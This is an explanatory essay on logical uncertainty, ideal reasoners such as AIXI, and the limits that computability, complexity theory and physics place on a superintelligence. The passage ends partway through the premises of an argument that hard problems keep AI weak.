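# Superintelligence, the limits of computation and logical uncertainty

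## Ideal reasoners, bounded reasoners and the question about superintelligence

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. For example, you might have the source code of a program that computes the billionth decimal digit of pi, but not have run it. The code determines the digit, so no measurement of the outside world would help. But until you run the program or compute the digit some other way, you can do little better than give each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten. An ideal reasoner, a hypothetical one with unlimited computation, would know the digit as soon as it read the code.

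Suppose somebody tosses a coin to choose between two such programs and runs the chosen one in a locked room. The ideal reasoner knows what each program would print but not which one ran. This is empirical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how the world is. More computing cannot remove it without an observation, such as someone looking at the screen.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, describes an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but can infer their consequences only very roughly. This agent has no empirical uncertainty, but its logical uncertainty leaves it unsure about nearly everything, including tomorrow's weather.

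Every real reasoner, human or machine, is a bounded agent, with finite time, memory and energy for computing. A superintelligence would be bounded too, though it is easy to picture one as an ideal reasoner. The discussion below covers how close a bounded agent can come to the ideal and where the shortfall matters.

### Logical omniscience

An ideal reasoner differs from a bounded one because it is logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of its beliefs. No one proposes this as a description of people. It follows from the standard mathematical model of knowledge, in which an agent knows a statement when that statement is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open. A logical truth holds in all possible worlds, so the agent automatically knows it. And if "A" and "A implies B" both hold in every open world, then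 so does B, and the agent knows B too.

Logicians call the second result principle K. Anyone who adopts these models must accept it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains, and it leads to the problem of logical omniscience. Each application of K looks harmless, since a person who knows A and knows that A implies B usually knows B. But K ignores the work each step takes. Applied repeatedly, it implies that an agent who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them, including theorems whose shortest proofs would fill more paper than exists. Ordinary probability theory also requires logical omniscience.

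### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Two mathematical constructions serve as the usual models of ideal reasoning. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols so far. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence, and discards each program whose output conflicts with the data. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

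A sequence that begins 01010101 could come from a short program that prints "01" forever, or from one that prints "01" four times and then only 1s. If the second program is ten bits longer, Solomonoff induction gives it only 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, and so assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing. Demski and Garrabrant give a natural interpretation of a program's weight as the probability that coin flips would produce that program when fed to a machine that can run any program.

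Solomonoff induction is an ideal because it is guaranteed to learn to predict about as well as any algorithm anyone could write. One way to score a predictor is by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, on this score, a mixture of hypotheses like Solomonoff's falls behind any single hypothesis in it by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. With Solomonoff's weights, a rival whose program is 1,000 bits long can gain at most 1,000 bits in total, even over a sequence of a trillion symbols.

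AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, turns this predictor into an agent. At each step, it sends an action to an unknown environment and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that compute the environment's replies, weighted as before. To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible course of the interaction up to some horizon. It averages over the environment's possible replies, using the weights of the programs that match the replies so far, and assumes that it will take the best available action at each of its own later turns. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward, receives the reply, and repeats the calculation. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that reveals something useful raises its expected later rewards.

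AIXI still has empirical uncertainty about which program its environment is, but it has no logical uncertainty because it knows what every candidate program would do.

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average runs over all computable environments with these weights. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment. Demski and Garrabrant regard the result as close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. Both points are fair, but AIXI is useful as a clear statement of what reasoning would look like if computation were unlimited. Both AIXI and Solomonoff induction are uncomputable, which means that no program on any machine can carry them out exactly.

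### What counts as superintelligence

The same report defines a superintelligence, or ASI, as an artificial system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A collective of millions of copies of one system can qualify, because Genewein and colleagues do not distinguish between an individual machine and a group of machines.

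They set the bar by comparing a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. The superintelligence must reliably do better, perhaps ten or more times faster. Even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 person-years, so the machine has to beat at least that much work within about a year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, and a group free to use any technology could in principle build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

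Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance, but they kept the contest. Because the contest measures a machine against people, it sets only a minimum standard. A system could meet that standard and still be unable to factor a large number or predict the output of a long program.

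AIXI is at the other end of the scale. Hutter and Shane Legg, who both co-wrote the report, had earlier proposed measuring intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the maximum score by construction. No machine can run AIXI, so every real machine must score below it, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as an endpoint that increasingly powerful systems approach. Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist and provably improve with more computing, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal step of improvement. The report likens the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to design a combustion engine.

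The definition of superintelligence sets a minimum level of ability, and the theory of ideal reasoners sets an unreachable maximum. Neither shows how far apart these levels are, or how far above the minimum a machine of realistic size could get.

### Algorithms, growth and hard problems

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can follow without judgement. A yes-or-no question with many instances, such as "is this number prime?", is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance. The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will ever halt.

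Decidable questions differ enormously in how much computation they require. Computer scientists measure this by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, written n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n squared. With exponential growth, such as 2 to the n, each extra unit of input multiplies the number of steps.

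| n | n squared | 2 to the n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 million billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, the 10,000 steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second. The exponential algorithm needs about 13 days for an input of length 50 and about 40 trillion years for one of length 100. A machine a thousand times faster could run the exponential algorithm on inputs only about ten units longer in the same time. It could run the n-squared algorithm on inputs about 32 times as long.

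"Polynomial" is still only a rough stand-in for "practical". An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but useless, and it is slower than one that takes 2^n steps until n gets close to 1,000.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, even on the hardest inputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs. But there are more than 10²⁶³ possible groups of 300 among just 1,000 users, and nobody knows a method of finding the right group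 that does significantly better than trying them all.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for each of them. The group-of-friends problem is NP-hard when the size of the group can grow with the network. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is also NP-hard. Tens of thousands of problems in NP are NP-hard, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does.

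Whether P equals NP was still unknown in December 2026, even after a remarkable run of mathematical results from AI systems. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) described proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that settle an algebraic analogue of the question, which researchers had long seen as a warm-up for it. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was not far off. The blog Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect one soon.

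The lack of a known fast algorithm for a problem is weaker evidence than it seems that none exists. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, but no one proved that it was also in P until three computer scientists in Kanpur did so in 2002.

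### What, how fast and how surely

Genewein and colleagues list limits that hold for any superintelligence, from the speed of light to undecidable questions, but concede that it is hard to tell from the list whether such a system could, for instance, cure ageing. One reason is that "how far could it reason?" can mean what it could work out at all, how quickly, or with what confidence, and a limit on one of these need not limit the others.

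Undecidability means that no algorithm can solve every case of a problem, though many cases may be easy. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops, but if a particular program stops after one second, running it for one second shows that it does. Exponential growth makes an answer impractical to reach, at least for an algorithm that has to search, even though the answer is computable in principle. A bounded agent can still reasonably assign a probability before doing the work, such as one in ten for each possible value of a digit of pi it hasn't computed. Experiments impose a different sort of delay, since thinking faster doesn't shorten a trial that no simulation can replace.

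Someone can find the best answer to a problem long before anyone proves that it is the best. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 Swedish places in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one per cent. The proof that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. A delivery firm could have used the route during those fourteen months without any loss, but a mathematician needed the proof to call it optimal.

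## What no machine can compute, and how much computing physics allows

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits and conclude from them that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Logic | Which questions any algorithm or set of axioms can settle |
| Complexity theory | Which answers a machine can reach in a practical amount of time |
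| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the speed and energy cost of computing, and the information that fits in a given space |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace, and the running time of large simulations |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, how fast and at what cost |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Prediction and control from incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |

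Better computers ease some of these limits, such as the time a large simulation takes, but the limits from logic would hold even for a machine with unlimited time and memory.

### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which reads the source code of any program P and uses H to check whether P would halt when given its own source code as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own source code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

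This proof does not depend on how fast H runs, how much memory it has or who wrote it, so a superintelligence that is itself a program could not do H's job either. Extending the result from programs to physical machines requires assuming that a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Turing used, can simulate any finite physical process. Genewein and colleagues call this a widely accepted conjecture and mention one dissenter, Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly uncomputable physics.

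The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states, so a program on it either stops within 2^m steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. The halting problem for real computers is therefore decidable in principle, because a slightly larger computer could count the steps to find out whether the program stops. This can still be hopeless in practice, since with only 500 bits of memory the count could reach 2^500, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, far more steps than the observable universe could have carried out in its history.

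### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to nearly every other property of a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means what the program returns for each input, so the theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as its length.

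To see why, imagine a checker that can tell, for any program, whether it returns 0 on every input. To find out whether a program P halts, someone could write a new program that ignores its input, runs P and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 on every input exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. This rules out a single checker that works on all programs. Programmers can still prove that a particular program behaves correctly, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

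Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. If a consistent system can express basic arithmetic, its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute.

A slightly weaker version follows quickly from the halting theorem. Suppose a system that proves only true statements could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it doesn't. Then anyone could solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs in order until one settled the case. Since the halting problem has no solution, some program must run forever without the system being able to prove that it does. More computing power doesn't help, as Ganguly (2025) points out in *Dual Computational Horizons*, because even an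 endless search cannot find a proof that doesn't exist.

### The Busy Beaver function

These theorems leave open how complicated a program must be before their limits apply to it. In 1962, Tibor Radó devised a game that gives a concrete answer. It uses simple Turing machines, each with a tape of cells that hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a small number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros.

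In principle, one could find BB(n) by listing all n-state machines, discarding those that never halt, and recording how long each of the others runs (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The hard part is discarding the machines that never halt. Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. Therefore, no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. For the same reason, BB(n) eventually outgrows every computable function.

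The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989, and a year later the researcher Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic position, completed the proof in 2024.

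The collaborators first cut nearly 17 trillion five-state machines down to 181,385,789 by removing redundant ones. They then wrote "deciders", algorithms that each determine whether the machines in some large family halt. The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many for any computer to simulate, so they had to prove that it would eventually loop. They verified the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

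BB(6), the most steps a six-state machine can take before halting, is much larger. A tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below it, has a value that can serve as the height of a second tower of twos. Blanchard and colleagues report that one six-state machine runs for more steps than the value of the second tower and then halts. People can know this only because they found rules that compress vast stretches of the machine's run into single steps.

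In August 2026 the status of 1,094 six-state machines was still unknown, according to Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, a Google DeepMind paper. One of them, nicknamed Antihydra, amounts to a simple game with two whole numbers, a counter that starts at 0 and a main number that starts at 4:

- If the main number is even, multiply it by one and a half, add 2, and raise the counter by 2.
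- If the main number is odd, add 1, multiply by one and a half, and lower the counter by 1.
- If the main number is odd when the counter is already at 0, halt.

The main number goes 4, 8, 14, 23, 36 and so on, while the counter goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 5. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the counter rises by half a unit per turn on average, and the longer the game lasts, the less likely the counter is ever to fall back to 0. This is a good reason to expect that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody has proved it. Whether it does is a clear case of logical uncertainty, since the rules and the starting numbers already determine the answer.

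Dos Santos and colleagues built a system on Google's Gemini models that looks for rules of this kind and proves them correct. It found rules for eleven six-state machines with no previously documented analysis, but it didn't establish whether any of the eleven halts. They argue that, however sophisticated AI becomes, the Busy Beaver function will keep producing problems beyond the reach of any given algorithm. That is true of any one fixed algorithm, but each BB(n) is still a definite number, and the halting theorem doesn't rule out settling the next machine with a new idea.

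### Where the usual axioms run out

A more specific limit comes from the standard axioms of mathematics, those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), from which almost all ordinary mathematics follows. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A programmer can write a Turing machine that checks every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of BB(n) for machines of that size or larger, because it could then prove that this machine never halts.

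The smallest such machine known has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026 and used Anthropic's model Claude to formalise the result. The first, from 2016, had 7,910 states. The record had stood at 432 for over a year. Then four new machines, three of them with help from AI models, lowered it to 215 within eleven days in October 2026.

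ZF can determine BB(5), so the smallest n for which it cannot determine BB(n) is between 6 and 215. Adding the axiom of choice, which gives ZFC, does not change this range. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot determine BB(20). After researchers showed how large BB(6) must be, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether to lower his guess to around 7. Both 20 and 7 are guesses, while the 215-state machine has been formally verified.

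A mathematician can go beyond ZF by adding the axiom "ZF is consistent", and can then immediately prove that the 215-state machine never halts. But the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency, so there is another machine that it cannot prove runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for which even a considerably stronger theory than ZF has no such proof. No program can keep adding correct axioms until every case is settled, because it would then solve the halting problem. A superintelligence could go beyond the axioms that people use, but it would have to decide which new ones to trust without a proof from the old ones.

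### Undecidable problems with easy cases

The Busy Beaver results suggest how common the easy cases of an undecidable problem can be. The deciders for five-state machines settled all but 13 of more than 181 million machines. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to write down a six-state machine, and researchers have reduced the unsettled ones to about a thousand.

These proportions are taken over all possible machines, most of which do something trivial. A deliberately hard case can be built with few states. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that tests the even numbers one by one and halts if it finds an exception, so deciding whether the machine halts would settle the conjecture.

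But a question can stay hard for a long time without being undecidable. Another machine, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. That conjecture, about how the primes are distributed, went unproved for more than 150 years. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a mathematician working with Claude had proved it and that specialists in the proof assistant Lean had verified the proof. If so, the proof settles one of the most famous halting questions without contradicting the halting theorem.

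Undecidability therefore gives little guidance on how capable a superintelligence could be. A machine that answered every mathematical question people have ever asked would still be unable to solve the halting problem, but it might never meet a case where that mattered.

### Why ideal prediction is uncomputable

Solomonoff induction runs into the halting problem because it needs to know the output of every program. A program might match the data so far and then run for a billion steps without printing anything. Its weight counts towards the next prediction only if it eventually prints another symbol, and no algorithm can determine this for every program.

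A real machine can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that print the data followed by a given continuation. The total rises towards its true value, but the machine cannot calculate how much is still missing. AIXI plans with the same mixture of programs, so it is uncomputable too.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that any computable method that is nearly as general has to be complicated. For any computable predictor that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol, a short additional program can run the predictor and print the opposite of each guess. The predictor is then wrong at every step, on a sequence that comes from a program only slightly longer than the predictor itself. Making the predictor give probabilities doesn't help, because the additional program can print whichever symbol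 the predictor assigns the lower probability.

Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Suppose a predictor with a complexity of 500 bits could learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. The sequence that contradicts the predictor at every symbol has a complexity of only a little over 500 bits, so the predictor would have to learn it. But it can't, because it gets every symbol wrong. In general, a predictor that can learn all sequences up to some level of complexity must itself be at least about that complex.

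The word "all" is essential here. A very simple predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, even though the sequence is far more complex than the predictor.

Legg also found a limit on proving that a predictor is powerful. For any level of complexity, there are programs that learn all sequences up to that level. But above a threshold that he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems, no proof can establish that any particular program does so. He expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

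The sequences that cause this difficulty take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce, which includes any sequence a physical process could plausibly generate. But to make its hundredth guess, this predictor has to try about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for up to the same number of steps each. In practice, the computation needed for prediction is a bigger obstacle than the complexity of the predictor. If the predictor has limited time, a program can again defeat it by running it and reversing each guess, which takes barely longer than running the predictor alone. Agents that try to predict their equals face the same problem.

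### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physics limits how much a machine can compute even when an algorithm exists. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 to one fixed state. This halves the number of states the memory could be in, which lowers its entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the memory must release heat into them.

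Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Current AI chips carry out very roughly a trillion simple arithmetic operations per joule, so each operation uses about 350 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Part of this gap is unavoidable in an ordinary circuit, which erases many bits during a single multiplication. If it erases a thousand, energy efficiency could still improve roughly 350,000-fold.

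The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match its abilities, given the right software. At that rate, the brain would do the equivalent of 50 trillion operations per joule, about fifty times as many as the chips. The comparison is loose, because Carlsmith was estimating what a computer would need, and the brain doesn't do arithmetic in this way. On the same figures, a one-gigawatt data centre performs about 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to a million brains.

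Landauer's bound applies only to erasure, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can work without erasing anything. A reversible computer records its steps, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record, so it never discards information. In principle it can use arbitrarily little energy per step. But it needs extra memory or steps, must run slowly to keep its energy losses low, and must still erase information whenever it corrects an error.

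### Limits on speed, memory and distance

Reversible computers still have a speed limit. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a physical system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Hans Bremermann had derived a similar limit in the 1960s of mc²/h for a mass m, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram.

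In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. If all the energy in its mass went into computing, it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure, and hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd didn't intend this as a design. To reach the limit, the kilogram would have to turn into radiation at around a billion degrees, and nobody knows how to control a computer in that state.

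Jacob Bekenstein derived a more general limit on memory in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The hot radiation in Lloyd's example stores far fewer bits, because Bekenstein's bound covers every possible form of matter and energy.

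The speed of light delays communication between the parts of any machine. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so it takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's one-litre computer. In that time, each of the computer's bits could change several billion times, so the parts would have to do most of their computing without exchanging signals.

The delay grows with the size of the machine. Light would take about 43 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, and nearly 17 minutes to cross a shell of solar collectors built around the Sun at the Earth's distance from it. Such a machine could run an enormous number of calculations side by side, but any calculation that needed results from opposite sides of the shell would have to wait for them.

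### What the headroom buys in a brute-force search

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same physics to the observable universe. He estimated that it could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits if one leaves out gravity.

A brute-force search tries every possible answer one by one, and a problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n of them. The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules in a year, enough for about 4 × 10⁵⁴ erasures at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. If testing an answer took only one erasure, far fewer than a real test would need, a machine using all that energy could try every answer to a problem with 181 yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁸¹ is about 3 × 10⁵⁴. The table also assumes one operation or erasure per answer throughout.

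| Computing budget | Operations or erasures | Yes-or-no choices covered |
|---|---|---|
| A one-gigawatt data centre for a year, at a trillion operations per joule | 3 × 10²⁸ | about 95 |
| The Sun's output for a year, at Landauer's bound and room temperature | 4 × 10⁵⁴ | about 181 |
| One kilogram of matter for a year, at Lloyd's limit | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | about 193 |
| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | about 399 |

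Going from the data centre to the Sun multiplies the available computation by about 10²⁶, but extends the search by fewer than 90 choices. Cooling the Sun-powered machine to 3 kelvin would cut the energy needed for each erasure by a factor of a hundred and add fewer than seven choices. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Another ten years at that rate would increase it a millionfold, which would add 20 choices.

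Reversible computing could beat the figure for the Sun, since that depends on Landauer's bound, but it could not beat the figure for the universe. A quantum computer would beat both. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs a number of operations equal to only about the square root of the number of possible answers, so it doubles the number of choices that a given number of operations can cover. With 10¹²⁰ operations, it could cover nearly 800 choices. That is still too few to find 300 mutual friends among 1,000 Facebook users by trying every group, because there are more than 10²⁶³ groups and searching them would take over 10¹³¹ operations.

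These limits leave immense room for most purposes. A task whose computation grows in proportion to its size could be 10²⁶ times larger with the Sun's resources than with the data centre's. Exponential searches gain far less. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy examples, and that progress has come from methods that leave most possibilities unexamined. The question for an NP-hard problem is whether such a method exists for it.

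## The argument that hard problems keep superintelligence weak

Many reasoning tasks, including calculating probabilities, planning and choosing moves in a board game, are NP-hard or harder. Several writers have inferred that even a very advanced AI could not do such tasks much better than people. The classification is correct, but the inference also depends on several other premises, most of which are false for most tasks.

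### Inference, planning and games

A Bayesian network is a compact way to write down how uncertain things depend on one another. For example, a burglary or an earthquake may set off an alarm, and the alarm may prompt a neighbour to phone. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables directly affecting it. Inference means calculating the probability of some variables after observing others, such as the chance of a burglary given a phone call. The direct method adds up the probabilities of every combination of the unobserved variables. With 100 yes-or-no variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

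Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is to determine whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list. In the encoding, each switch is a fair coin toss, and an added variable is true when all the conditions hold. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when the SAT problem has a solution. Multiplying that probability by the number of possible settings gives the number of solutions, so exact inference is also at least as hard as counting them.

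Accepting a rough answer doesn't help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, this holds for any fixed error below 0.5, and always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

To see why, take a SAT problem with 100 switches and add one more coin. If the coin lands heads, a light comes on when the random switch settings meet every condition. If it lands tails, the light comes on with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, whatever the switches do. Suppose the light is on. If the SAT problem has no solution, the coin must have landed tails. If it has even one solution, heads is at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as tails. The probability of heads is therefore either zero or almost exactly 1, so even a very rough estimate of it would show whether the SAT problem has a solution.

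The standard model of planning is a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state of the world with known probabilities and brings some reward. Polynomial-time algorithms find the best plan if the planner always sees the current state. If it gets only partial observations, the plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of them, and 50 yes-or-no observations have about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences.

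Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with partial observations is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP. They also found that an agent with partial observations probably can't act both optimally and efficiently, even after unlimited computation beforehand. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that if the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists.

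To classify how hard a board game is, computer scientists allow boards of any size and ask who wins from a given position if both sides play perfectly. The difficulty of that question depends on how the rules end long games. Chess is PSPACE-complete with a generalised version of the 50-move rule, which declares a draw after too many moves without progress. Without that rule it is EXP-complete, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Demaine and Hearn note in *Playing Games with Algorithms* that this is one of the few results that prove a problem hard without relying on unproven assumptions. Perfect play in this version has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

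A rule against repeating any position makes games shorter but can make them harder to analyse, because the players must keep track of the whole history. Bläser and Czerner (2026) proved in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that Go with such a rule is EXPSPACE-complete when the input includes a compact record of earlier positions. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory.

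| Task, for inputs of any size | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exact inference in a Bayesian network | NP-hard, and at least as hard as counting solutions |
| Inference to within any fixed error below 0.5 | NP-hard |
| Planning when the state is visible | Polynomial time |
| Planning a limited number of steps with partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning without a time limit, with partial observations | Undecidable |
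| Chess with a limit on moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess without that limit, and Go under Japanese rules | EXP-complete |
| Chess with no repeated positions | EXPSPACE-complete |

### From hard problems to weak AI

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed British AI research and blamed its disappointments in automated theorem proving on the "combinatorial explosion". The number of possibilities grew so fast that it cancelled out the gains from better computers. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts this criticism and explains the reasoning behind it. Deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms is so complex a problem that no computer people could build will solve arbitrary instances of it.

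The novelist Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to superintelligence in two guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross. His main example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required rises steeply with their size. If it grows with the square of the size, as it does for the fastest and least accurate methods, a trillion times more computing can handle molecules a million times larger. For a widely used accurate method, whose computation grows with the seventh power, the molecules can be only about 50 times larger. If each added unit of size doubles the computation, they can be only about 40 units larger. Naam expected designing more intelligent machines to get steeply harder too, so that each generation of AI would add less than the one before.

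Hertling (2014) replied in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* that the question is like estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires combining several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, made a milder claim in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. He argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who make progress on hard problems need not fear for their jobs, at least for now. GeekWire reported in 2025 that he thought AI still couldn't create new abstract concepts and reason about them, but eventually would.

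The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the missing steps of this kind of argument:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or in similarly difficult classes.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
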